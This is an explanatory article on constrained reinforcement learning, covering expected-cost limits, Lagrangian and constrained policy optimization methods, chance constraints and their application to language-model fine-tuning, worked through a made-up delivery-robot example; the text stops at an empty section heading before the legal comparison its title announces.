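# Risk limits in reinforcement learning and the legal test for reckless risk-taking

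## Maximising reward while limiting harm

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called the agent, tries out actions, receives a number after each one that measures how well it is doing, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. The method has produced superhuman players of Go and StarCraft, and engineers have used it to control complex robots and to choose what people see on social media (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Most of those successes came from simulators, where a bad move hurts nobody, but a robot on a real pavement can knock someone over. Constrained reinforcement learning addresses this problem by giving the agent two numbers, one for success at the task and one for harm, and training it to maximise the first while keeping the second within a limit.

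### States, actions, rewards and policies

A state is a description of the agent's situation at a given moment. For a delivery robot, it might include the robot's position, its load and the people nearby. When the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, partly by chance, and it enters a new state and receives a reward, a number that the designer's program computes from what has just happened. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, from its starting state to the end of the task. The starting state is also a matter of chance in the standard definitions, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out.

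One policy can therefore produce many different trajectories, so the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest average total reward. Many formulations also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no end. It is less obvious whether harm should be discounted in the same way, and practice differs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) presents a training algorithm that discounts harm at the same rate as reward, so a late collision weighs less than an early one. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) sets its limit on the undiscounted sum of harm.

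### A separate number for harm

In ordinary reinforcement learning, harm can influence the agent only through the reward. The constrained version adds a cost, a number that measures harm separately from reward. The agent receives both at every step, and the cost of a trajectory, C, is the sum of the costs at each step.

The cost can be very simple. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments in which a robot moves through a cluttered space to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Reward rises with progress on the task. By default, the cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a marked danger area or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. The software does not set a limit on acceptable cost, so the designer has to choose one.

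The general form of the problem is:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to harm(C) ≤ limit

Here harm(C) is some summary of the costs a policy produces. A policy is feasible if it stays within the limit, and no amount of reward makes up for exceeding it. For example, when Ray and colleagues compare trained agents, they rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it.

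The form does not specify how to summarise cost. Wachi and colleagues review seven common formulations, from a cap on the expected total to a requirement that the cost stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1. Researchers also disagree about what safety means. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that some call an agent safe if it never enters a state that people have labelled unsafe, while others call it safe if it can undo every mistake. Ray and colleagues reject reversibility as a general standard because it rules out good actions that are irreversible.

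A designer who specifies a separate cost can still measure the wrong thing. A cost function that leaves out some kind of injury will produce an agent that inflicts it, so critics have said that constraints only move the problem of specifying behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements just as they learn rewards, and they conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use in training an agent to assemble another, whereas a cost for striking a human applies to both tasks. The conjecture seems plausible for physical injury, but they do not test it.

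### Four routes for a delivery robot

The example used throughout is a fictitious delivery robot that picks one of four routes for each trip. The numbers are also made up, with the danger exaggerated to keep the arithmetic short.

| Route | Reward | Harm to other people | Chance per trip | Cost when it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | none | – | 0 |
| B | 8 | a broken leg | 4% | 20 |
| C | 10 | a death | 0.5% | 400 |
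| D | 7 | jostling | 100% | 1.5 |

Each trip is one trajectory with a single choice, so discounting has no effect. A policy is a rule for picking the route, possibly at random with fixed odds. A trip counts as a violation if its cost exceeds the cost limit, ℓ = 10. Broken legs and deaths are violations, but jostling is not, even though it happens on every trip along route D.

### How a limit differs from a penalty

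An alternative to a limit is to subtract w points from the reward for every unit of cost and train the agent to maximise what is left. The average cost per trip is 0 on route A, 0.8 on B, 2 on C and 1.5 on D. With w = 1, the four routes score 6, 7.2, 8 and 5.5, so the robot takes route C and kills someone about once in 200 trips. With w = 2, it takes route B, which scores 6.4. When w is above 2.5, it takes route A.

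With four routes and known odds, a designer can work out in advance what each w will lead to. In a realistic problem, nobody knows until training is over. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty, and that even a penalty that ends in safe behaviour doesn't limit the harm done while the agent is learning. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine beforehand and the pay is high enough, reckless driving becomes worth the fines. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it.

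Small errors in the penalty can have large effects. In one experiment in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated walking robot earned reward for moving in a circle. With a penalty of 1, it earned the reward but did far too much of what the penalty was meant to discourage, while a penalty of 5 stopped that behaviour but kept the robot from ever learning to earn reward. The paper's constrained method found a workable penalty automatically.

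Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, measured the guesswork involved in choosing penalties for neural networks generally. In one test, finding a penalty that switched off half of a network's connections took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can reach that target in one. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, met that target. A method that adjusts the penalty during training met it at 15 of 20 settings of its own step size, and reached 84% accuracy against 74% for the closest fixed penalty. They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. Neither test involves reinforcement learning, so the figures show how awkward penalties can be to tune but are weak evidence of how much effort a robot designer would save.

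Their other complaint concerns accountability. A stated limit is a claim that someone can check, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number, whereas a penalty contains no such claim. If an engineer lowers the delivery robot's w from 2 to 1.5, the change looks like routine tuning, but it moves the robot from route B, where the harm is broken legs, to route C, where the harm is deaths. A limit can be just as lenient, since a cap of 2 on average cost would also allow route C, but the cap at least shows how much average harm the designer has accepted.

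Even a designer who knew the right penalty could fail to get the desired policy. Csaba Szepesvári shows why in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). In his simplest case an agent has two actions, with rewards of −1 and 0, and the designer requires it to take the −1 action at least half the time. The best policy takes each action with probability one half. If the designer replaces the requirement with a bonus of w for the −1 action, the agent never takes that action when w is below 1 and always takes it when w is above 1. At exactly 1 all policies tie, including the one that never takes the −1 action. The desired policy is then optimal, but the agent has no reason to choose it over the others. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the correct penalty is enough. His remedy is to keep adjusting w while the agent learns.

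The point bears on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions under which the claim is true. Constrained problems can violate one of them, called independence, which requires that anyone who prefers X to Y still prefers X when both come with the same chance of some third outcome instead. Suppose a rule maximises reward while keeping the average safety score at zero or above. Option Y brings reward 1 and safety −1. Option X is a coin toss between that result and a safe one with reward 0 and safety +1. X averages 0.5 in reward and 0 in safety, so the rule permits X, forbids Y and ranks X higher. If each option is then given a one-half chance of turning into the safe result, X falls to 0.25 in reward, while Y averages 0.5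 in reward and 0 in safety. Y now ranks higher, because the added chance of a safe result has raised its average safety to the permitted level. No single reward can reproduce this change in ranking.

Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for soft preferences, and keep constraints for requirements that are not negotiable, since a hard limit can be stricter than the subject warrants. Jostling on a pavement may be one such subject. Limits also have a weakness that penalties lack. Once harm is below the limit, the agent gains no reward by reducing it further, so it will cause as much harm as the limit allows whenever doing so increases its reward. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing harm further no longer makes a system usefully safer. That is easy to accept for a tolerance on a machine part, but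 much harder for broken legs, where one fewer is always an improvement.

### Three ways to set the limit

A designer who has settled on a limit must still decide what to limit. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which grew out of video game development, lets the designer state directly how often certain events should occur, because hand-tuned rewards coped badly as the desired behaviour became more complex. Frequency is one possibility, and designers of safe agents mostly choose among three questions:

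- How much harm does the agent do on average? A constrained Markov decision process, in its standard form, puts the limit here.
- How often does it do serious harm, meaning harm above ℓ? A chance constraint limits this frequency.
- How bad are the worst cases? Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures the average cost among them.

The delivery routes show that the answers can differ. Route D does more harm on average than route B but never produces a violation. Route B produces violations eight times as often as route C, but its victims survive.

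A limit on average cost does not guarantee safety in every case. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its safety guarantee covers expected cost and does not ensure that each trajectory stays under the limit. According to *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), a limit on the average leaves room for dangerous behaviour in rare situations, and the robot navigation paper uses CVaR for much the same reason. However, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a suitable choice of cost, a limit on the average can also enforce a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region, although the two problems are not equivalent.

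Judges and juries in criminal cases assess recklessness differently, by asking whether the risk was substantial and whether it was justified. A designer choosing a risk limit has reason to compare the two approaches. A limit that leaves room for injury allows the agent to endanger other people for the sake of reward, and criminal courts have long had to decide when a person may do that.

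## Constrained Markov decision processes, which limit expected harm

The most widely used limit applies to average harm. A Markov decision process is a model of states, actions and rewards in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more measures of harm, called costs, and limits the expected total of each. Eitan Altman published the standard treatment of the theory in 1999, and engineers have since applied it to electricity grids, communication networks, robots and finance.

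With a single cost and a budget b, the problem is:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

R is the total reward of a trajectory, and E is the average over the trajectories the policy can produce. If the designer discounts future rewards and costs, R and C are the discounted totals. The cost limit ℓ applies to the cost of a single trajectory, while the budget b applies to the policy's average cost.

### Why the problem is tractable

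A policy affects expected cost in a tangled way, because a different action at the first step changes which states the agent reaches at every later step. The calculation becomes simple if one describes a policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. This description is the occupancy measure:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

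The sum runs over all steps t. Early visits count for more than late ones, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. If c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, then

E[C] = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ρ(s, a) × c(s, a)

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. Expected reward has the same form. Both are linear in ρ, so doubling the frequency of a dangerous action doubles its contribution to expected cost.

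Some sets of frequencies are impossible, since an agent can't spend time in a state it never reaches. For each state, the frequency of visits must equal the frequency of starting there plus the frequency of arriving there, with the proper discounting. These conditions are also linear in ρ, so finding the best policy is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently. The designer then recovers the policy by setting the probability of action a in state s to ρ(s, a) divided by the total frequency of state s.

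The method requires known transition probabilities and one discount factor for everything. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that even checking whether any policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard when there are many constraints with different discount factors. No known algorithm for NP-hard problems stays fast as the problem grows. A designer who wants to discount several kinds of harm at different rates may therefore need much more computation.

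The linear program also implies that an agent gains nothing by remembering its past, because a policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce the occupancy measure of any other policy. That policy may have to randomise, however. Szepesvári shows that the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one, and that even deciding whether a deterministic policy can satisfy the constraints is NP-hard. His proof turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a round trip through a network can visit every point exactly once, into a CMDP. Each point becomes a state, each link becomes an action, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the starting point. If there are N points, a deterministic agent collects a total of exactly 1/(1 − γ^N) only by returning to the start every N steps and visiting every other point on the way. Constraints that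 require this exact total can therefore be satisfied only if the round trip exists.

In a CMDP, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the right behaviour in one state can depend on how often the agent starts in another. In a second example from the same post, an agent starts either on the left or on the right. Moving from left to right earns reward but scores −1 for safety, staying on the left scores 0, and starting on the right scores +1. The average safety score must be at least 0, and only the first step counts. If half of all runs start on the left, the agent may move every time. If three quarters do, it must stay put in two thirds of those left-hand starts, and if all of them do, it may never move. The move is equally dangerous in each case, but the fewer runs start on the right, the less their positive scores can offset it.

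### The delivery robot on a budget of 1

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot sets b = 1. Routes A and B, with expected costs of 0 and 0.8, are within the budget. Routes C and D, at 2 and 1.5, exceed it. A robot that must always take the same route will take B and earn 8.

The robot can get a higher expected reward if it may choose its route at random. Route B leaves 0.2 of the budget unused, and each trip moved from B to C adds 1.2 to expected cost, so the robot can take C on 0.2/1.2 = 1/6 of its trips and B on the rest. Its expected cost is then 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 2 = 1, and its expected reward is 5/6 × 8 + 1/6 × 10 ≈ 8.33. No other mixture within the budget has a higher expected reward. Under mild conditions, a problem with J constraints has an optimal solution that mixes at most J + 1 deterministic policies, so a problem with one constraint, like this one, needs at most two.

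The gain of 0.33 comes from taking the fatal route on one trip in six, which kills someone about once in 1,200 trips overall. A robot that always took route B would kill nobody, and both robots satisfy the designer's limit.

### The price of harm

The multiplier λ comes from turning the constraint into a charge. The Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is

L(policy, λ) = E[R] − λ × (E[C] − b), with λ ≥ 0

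The objective L falls by λ for every unit of expected cost above the budget and rises by λ for every unit below it. For a fixed λ, maximising L is equivalent to training with a penalty of λ per unit of cost.

For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L is at least as high as the best reward available within the budget, because a policy that keeps to the budget has E[C] − b ≤ 0 and the extra term cannot lower its score. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the reward the constrained agent can get, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest bound. For the delivery robot, λ = 1 gives a bound of 9, λ = 2 gives 8.4, and the lowest bound is 8.33, at λ = 5/3.

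With that penalty of 5/3, route B scores 8 − 5/3 × 0.8 = 6.67 and route C scores 10 − 5/3 × 2 = 6.67, while route A scores 6 and route D scores 4.5. Routes B and C have to tie, because if one scored higher, the robot would have no reason to mix them. But because they tie, the penalty alone can't determine the 5 to 1 mix, which is the limitation of fixed penalties that Szepesvári pointed out.

λ also measures what the budget costs the designer. If b rises from 1 to 2, the robot can take route C every time, and its reward rises from 8.33 to 10, a gain of 5/3. The price depends on the budget. For budgets between 0 and 0.8 the robot mixes A and B, and a unit of harm is worth 2.5 in reward. Above 2 the limit no longer binds and the price falls to zero. A designer who picks a budget has thus put a price on harm without naming one, though whether such a price amounts to a justification for the harm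 is a separate question.

### When the price gives the exact answer

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest upper bound and the best achievable value, and in many optimisation problems it is greater than zero. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero here if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below every budget (Slater's condition). The result covers all randomised policies. Altman had already found, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, that there is no gap between the corresponding linear programs under suitable conditions.

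In their proof, Paternain and colleagues examine how the best achievable reward changes with the budget. If the occupancy measures of the best policy for a small budget and the best policy for a large one are averaged, some policy produces the resulting frequencies. Because reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, that policy earns the average of the two rewards at the average of the two costs. The graph of best reward against budget therefore never dips below the straight line between two of its points. Because the graph has this shape, at any budget that meets Slater's condition there is a straight line that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else, and the slope of that line is λ.

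If the delivery robot cannot randomise and has to stick to one route, the graph is a staircase, with a reward of 6 for budgets below 0.8, 8 for budgets from 0.8 up to 2, and 10 for budgets of 2 or more. Any straight line that touches the staircase at b = 1 falls below it somewhere else. At that budget the best fixed route gets a reward of 8, but the lowest bound is still 8.33, which leaves a gap of 0.33.

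Practical agents use neural networks, which can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap is then at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε limits how far the network may be from the policy it has to imitate. At γ = 0.99, the bound is proportional to 100ε. They acknowledge that most networks in use don't meet the assumption that they can imitate policies this closely, because they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution over actions. In their small grid-world test, an agent could reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When an exact algorithm found the best route for each penalty on using the unsafe bridge, the gap effectively vanished. With approximate learning, the gap shrank more slowly, and with a very coarse representation of the grid, the agent failed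 to learn a successful policy.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multipliers. That seems right about the value of the best policy, but the ties make the policy itself harder to find than the paper suggests.

### Lagrangian methods

Most practical algorithms search for the policy and the price together. The basic version in Paternain and colleagues' paper repeats these steps:

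1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Train the agent to maximise reward minus λ times cost.
3. Measure the average cost of the resulting policy.
4. Raise λ in proportion to the excess if the cost is over budget, or lower it in proportion to the shortfall if it is under, but never below zero.
5. Go back to step 2.

In the delivery robot example, suppose λ changes after each round by half the difference between cost and budget. At λ = 0 the robot takes route C, which is 1 over budget, so λ rises to 0.5. The robot stays on route C at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At λ = 2 it switches to route B, which is 0.2 under budget, so λ falls by 0.1 per round. When λ reaches 1.6, route C scores higher again. The robot takes it once, and λ rises to 2.1. The pattern then repeats, with five rounds on route B for every round on route C.

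The rounds of the cycle average out to the best policy, but the robot never follows that policy in any one round. It always takes B or always takes C, and if training stops on a C round, the robot's expected cost is twice the limit. One remedy is to store the policies from all the rounds and draw one at random for each trip. Averaging them into a single network is harder. According to *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024), neural network parameters can't be averaged straightforwardly, and several research groups have designed algorithms whose last policy converges to the solution. One adds an extra penalty term to the Lagrangian, and another smooths the problem by regularising it.

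Existing theoretical guarantees for such methods allow the same cancellation. As Müller, Alatur and colleagues observe in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, a cautious result in one round can offset a violation in another, so the guarantees cover the final mixture but not the learning process.

Fully training a policy for every value of λ would take too long, so most implementations update the policy and λ together. Paternain and colleagues describe versions in which the policy changes faster than λ. Szepesvári sketches the reverse, in which the policy changes slowly and λ responds quickly to it.

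### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, is an attempt to keep the agent close to its budget throughout training. A Lagrangian method carries its price over from one round to the next, so the price can lag behind when the agent's behaviour changes. CPO computes a new price at every update. As *Constrained Policy Optimization* describes it, one update works as follows:

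1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
2. Estimate from them the expected cost, and how small changes to the network would alter reward and cost.
3. Among the policies close to the current one, find the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within budget. The method measures closeness by the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and the permitted neighbourhood is the trust region.
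4. Check the result against the recorded data, and shorten the step until the estimates satisfy the constraints.
5. If no nearby policy is within budget, ignore reward and take the step that lowers cost fastest.

Step 3 is manageable for a network with thousands of parameters because the method approximates reward and cost as linear within the trust region. This lets it solve a much smaller dual problem, with one variable for each constraint and one for the size of the step.

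The predictions in step 3 use the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit others. The paper bounds the resulting error. If the current policy and the new one differ by at most κ on the measure of closeness, the new policy satisfies

E[C] ≤ b + √(2κ) × γ × m / (1 − γ)²

where m is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost compared with the old policy's. For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times m. The guarantee is real but often too loose to reassure anyone who has to stand near the robot, and it leaves out errors from estimating costs on limited data. The paper therefore adds a safety margin in some experiments, by charging the agent for the estimated probability that it will soon enter an unsafe state.

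In a later method, from *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), each update first takes the step that most improves reward, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint.

### How well the methods keep to the budget

The 2017 experiments with CPO used simulated robots, from a simple moving point to a humanoid. The tasks were the circle run mentioned earlier, with a safe area narrower than the circle, and collecting apples among bombs. Each setting had five or ten training runs, and CPO held the cost close to its limit in every setting. A Lagrangian method with equivalent policy updates usually ended within the limit but kept to it less consistently during training. For instance, a four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty weight increased. Starting with a penalty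 weight of 1,000 kept the point robot safe but substantially reduced its reward.

A more recent comparison is less favourable. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) trained CPO in three simulated environments, with 30 runs in each. They gave a trajectory a cost of 1 if its accumulated harm exceeded a fixed level and 0 otherwise. Expected cost is then the share of trajectories over that level, so their budget of 0.02 allowed 2%. The table compares CPO with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the constraint, using averages over the second half of training.

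| Task | Over the level, CPO | Over the level, PPO | Reward, CPO | Reward, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a limited battery | 3.0% | 69.4% | 203 | 1,321 |
| Robot moving to a target among hazards | 6.0% | 51.2% | 12.1 | 69.0 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 4.1% | 30.8% | 0.96 | 1.0 |

CPO removed most of the violations but still produced 1.5 to 3 times as many as the budget allowed. No run in the first two environments met the budget, and only 7% did in the third. Tangri and Calliess were testing their own rival method. The all-or-nothing cost also puts CPO at a disadvantage because, at a violation rate of 2%, a batch of 100 trajectories contains on average only two violations to learn from. The results are strong evidence that CPO can exceed a tight budget on rare events, but weaker evidence about its performance when costs arise at every step.

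### Expected-cost limits for language models

Wachi and colleagues describe the fine-tuning of language models as an emerging and crucial use of safe reinforcement learning. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on human feedback by having people judge its answers and training it to give the kind they prefer. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harmfulness, being helpful can conflict with avoiding harm, because a refusal is harmless but often unhelpful.

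Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early and representative example of applying this approach to language models. It collects separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, using the first to train a reward model and the second to train a cost model. The language model then learns to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit, with each complete answer treated as one trajectory. A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight given to harm during training.

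The average in this case covers prompts as well as answers. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for help with a serious crime, and the model's answers to all the others have a cost of zero. Fully complying with the criminal request adds only a thousandth of that answer's cost to the average. The limit may therefore allow it, depending on how high a cost the cost model assigns to such an answer and how often people make such requests.

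### What an average leaves uncontrolled

The delivery robot has the same problem. A budget of 1 rules out the jostling on route D but permits a mixture that includes a route that can kill someone. The designer could raise the cost of a death from 400 to 4,000. Route C would then have an expected cost of 20, and the best mixture would use it on about 1% of trips, killing someone about once in 19,200 trips. At any finite cost, the best mixture still includes route C, because route B leaves part of the budget unused and route C remains the most rewarding way to use the rest.

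In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) explain why limits on expected cost remain attractive. A limit on the probability of a high-cost trajectory depends on the whole distribution of trajectory costs, so the problem loses the linear structure that makes a CMDP easy to solve.

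## Chance constraints, which limit the probability of harm

A chance constraint limits how often the cost of a trajectory exceeds the cost limit ℓ. The designer also chooses a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable probability of such a violation. The problem is then:

maximise E[R] subject to P(C > ℓ) ≤ δ

With δ = 1%, in the long run at most one trajectory in 100 may exceed the limit ℓ. The operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced constraints of this form in 1959 for planning under uncertainty, and engineers now use them in energy systems, transport and finance.

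Chemical engineers have a particular reason to want chance constraints, because a reactor that leaves its safe range may be dangerous even if it behaves well on average. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, object that meeting a limit in expectation means, very loosely, breaking it half the time. That is about right when outcomes are spread evenly around the limit. When harm is rare and severe, violations can be much less frequent. For example, the delivery robot on an expected-cost budget of 1 causes a violation on about 3.4% of trips. But a designer can't work out this frequency from the budget alone.

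### Which event the limit covers

A per-step constraint caps the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step separately, while a joint constraint caps the probability of ever entering one during the trajectory.

The gap between a per-step constraint and a joint constraint, which covers all the steps together, can grow with the number of steps. In *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated car to follow another closely, which reduces wind resistance, while keeping a minimum distance. In the stricter of their two tests, the car had to keep that distance throughout 40 steps of a tenth of a second each, with probability 99.9%. If they had instead required 99.9% at each step, the probability of coming too close at least once could have ranged from 0.1%, if all the lapses fell in the same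 runs, to 4%, if each fell in a different run. The joint constraint seems better suited to physical safety, since one collision is enough to hurt someone.

The two versions coincide when the tolerance is zero. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring safety with probability 1 usually reduces reward.

Designers also have to decide whether a violation means entering an unsafe state or accumulating too much cost. Suppose a shift of seven deliveries counts as one trajectory, with ℓ still at 10. Each trip along route D adds a jostling cost of 1.5, so the seventh raises the total from 9 to 10.5 and makes the shift a violation, even though no single trip exceeds the limit.

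A designer can express each kind of limit as the other. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1 and ℓ = 0, exceeding the cost limit means entering an unsafe state at least once. Conversely, the designer can include the remaining budget in the state and treat any state with a negative budget as unsafe.

### Turning the probability into an expectation

An indicator is a number that equals 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. Its average is the probability of the event, so

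P(C > ℓ) = E[indicator of C > ℓ]

A chance constraint is therefore a limit on expected cost, with the all-or-nothing cost that Tangri and Calliess used in their test of CPO. This means the standard algorithms can be used, but the problem is still difficult.

The new cost gives the agent little information to learn from. A trajectory with a cost of 9.9 scores the same as a harmless one, so the agent learns nothing from near misses. Lu and Yi estimate how to lower the violation probability by recording which actions the agent took in trajectories that ended in violation. With a tolerance of 1%, nearly all trajectories end without a violation, and these contribute zero to the estimate. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the indicator tended to stall learning in experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone, possibly for this reason. Peng and colleagues replace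 the indicator with a smooth function that takes intermediate values near the boundary. As the function becomes steeper, its gradient approaches that of the true probability.

The agent also needs to keep track of its accumulated cost, which is how much harm it has done so far. A robot about to make its seventh delivery may take route D if it has taken it five times before, but not if it has taken it six times, even if its position, load and surroundings are identical in the two cases. In a CMDP, by contrast, the current state is enough to choose the best action.

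Another difficulty is that averaging two permitted policies can produce a forbidden one. Suppose the robot makes two trips and can take a crowded shortcut on either, at a cost of 6 each time. One policy takes the shortcut only on the first trip, and another takes it only on the second. Both have a total cost of 6, so neither ever exceeds ℓ = 10. Their average takes the shortcut on each trip with probability one half, independently, so a quarter of its shifts cost 12 and it is forbidden. The set of permitted policies is therefore not convex, and many efficient optimisation methods need a convex set.

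The example also shows why the linear program for CMDPs no longer works. A robot that chose between the two original policies with a single coin toss at the start of the shift would take the shortcut with the same probability on each trip but never cause a violation. The two robots have the same occupancy measure but different violation probabilities.

Even with known probabilities, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. Lu and Yi prove this with the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. They turn each item into a state where the agent either takes the item or skips it. Taking it earns a reward proportional to its value and adds a cost proportional to its weight. Since nothing is random, the violation probability is 0 if the chosen items fit and 1 if they don't.

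The same construction works for a limit on expected cost, because without randomness the cost equals its average. The proof alone therefore does not show that chance constraints are harder. If the agent may randomise, the expected-cost problem becomes a linear program. Under a chance constraint, the best randomised policy would take every item with probability δ and follow a solution to the knapsack problem the rest of the time, so finding it would still require solving that problem.

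### The union bound

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by enforcing a stricter limit that is easier to handle. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a trajectory. If the agent enters an unsafe state at all, N is at least 1, so the indicator of that event is never larger than N. Taking averages gives

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[N] = Σ P(unsafe at step t)

where the sum runs over all steps. This is the union bound. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the joint constraint holds, and because N adds up step by step, the stricter limit is an ordinary CMDP constraint.

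*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* expresses the constraint E[N] ≤ δ, where N is the number of unsafe steps, as a limit on expected cost. Over T + 1 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1). The expected total cost is at most zero exactly when E[N] ≤ δ. The paper credits this result to Paternain and colleagues' *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2023).

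The converse fails because unsafe steps can cluster. Suppose a robot enters a danger area in 1% of its runs and then stays there for 100 steps. Its policy satisfies a joint constraint of 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps per run is 1, a hundred times the tolerance. The stricter limit would rule out this policy. How much reward the designer loses as a result depends on how long the agent tends to stay in danger once it enters.

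Discounting creates a problem in the opposite direction. If later costs count for less, an agent can satisfy the discounted limit while concentrating its unsafe steps near the end. The paper shows that the guaranteed bound on the violation probability then rises from δ to

δ × (1/(T + 1)) × Σ γ^(−k), with k running from 0 to T

Each of the humanoid's training runs lasted ten seconds, with 50 decisions per second. Over those 500 steps, discounting at γ = 0.99 would weaken a guarantee of 1% to one of about 30%. The designer can restore the 1% guarantee by tightening the limit by the same factor.

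The paper's experiments used a smoothed version of the step-by-step cost, which also rewards staying away from the edge of the safe region. In one task, a robot had to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres. The paper's method did better than CPO on both safety and reward. It was also safer than a Lagrangian method, while earning very similar reward. An ordinary penalty did about as well, but only with a well-chosen weight. The paper acknowledges that the experiments did not meet some of the conditions of its safety theorems, so the results support the practical method more than the guarantee.

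A similar substitute exists for accumulated cost. Every trajectory that violates the limit costs more than ℓ, so E[C] must be at least ℓ × P(C > ℓ). This is Markov's inequality, and it means that keeping expected cost at or below δℓ is enough to satisfy the chance constraint. For the delivery robot with δ = 1%, the substitute limit is 0.1. This rules out always taking route D, which never violates the original limit but has an average cost of 1.5. If the robot had to stick to one route, it would have to take A under the substitute limit.

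### Safety margins and simulated runs

Petsagkourakis and colleagues work with the probability itself. They train the controller against stricter limits than the real ones, moving each limit inwards by a margin called a backoff, and then adjust the margins as follows:

1. Train a policy with the current margins.
2. Simulate many runs and count the share that satisfies all the real limits throughout.
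3. Use the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on the true probability of satisfying them.
4. Change the margins to bring this bound as close as possible to the required probability, and repeat.

Margins that are too small allow too many violations, while margins that are too large reduce performance or leave no policy that can satisfy the tightened limits. The confidence bound matters because a policy can look safer in a limited number of runs than it is. When the tolerance is small, it takes many runs to check whether the policy meets it.

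Lagrangian methods can adjust λ, the penalty weight on harm, from the measured violation probability, but Peng and colleagues found that λ can stay too high for a long time when the tolerance is very small. If the required safety is 99.9%, a policy that is safe half the time falls short by 0.499, and λ rises in proportion. A perfectly safe policy exceeds the requirement by only 0.001, so it takes 499 rounds of perfect safety to undo the increase from one such shortfall, and the agent is overly cautious throughout. They made λ respond directly to the latest shortfall, and slowed or stopped the build-up from past shortfalls while the current one is large. In the car-following task, they report that this method met the constraint and earned more reward than a fixed penalty weight or the ordinary Lagrangian method.

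### A certificate for the violation probability

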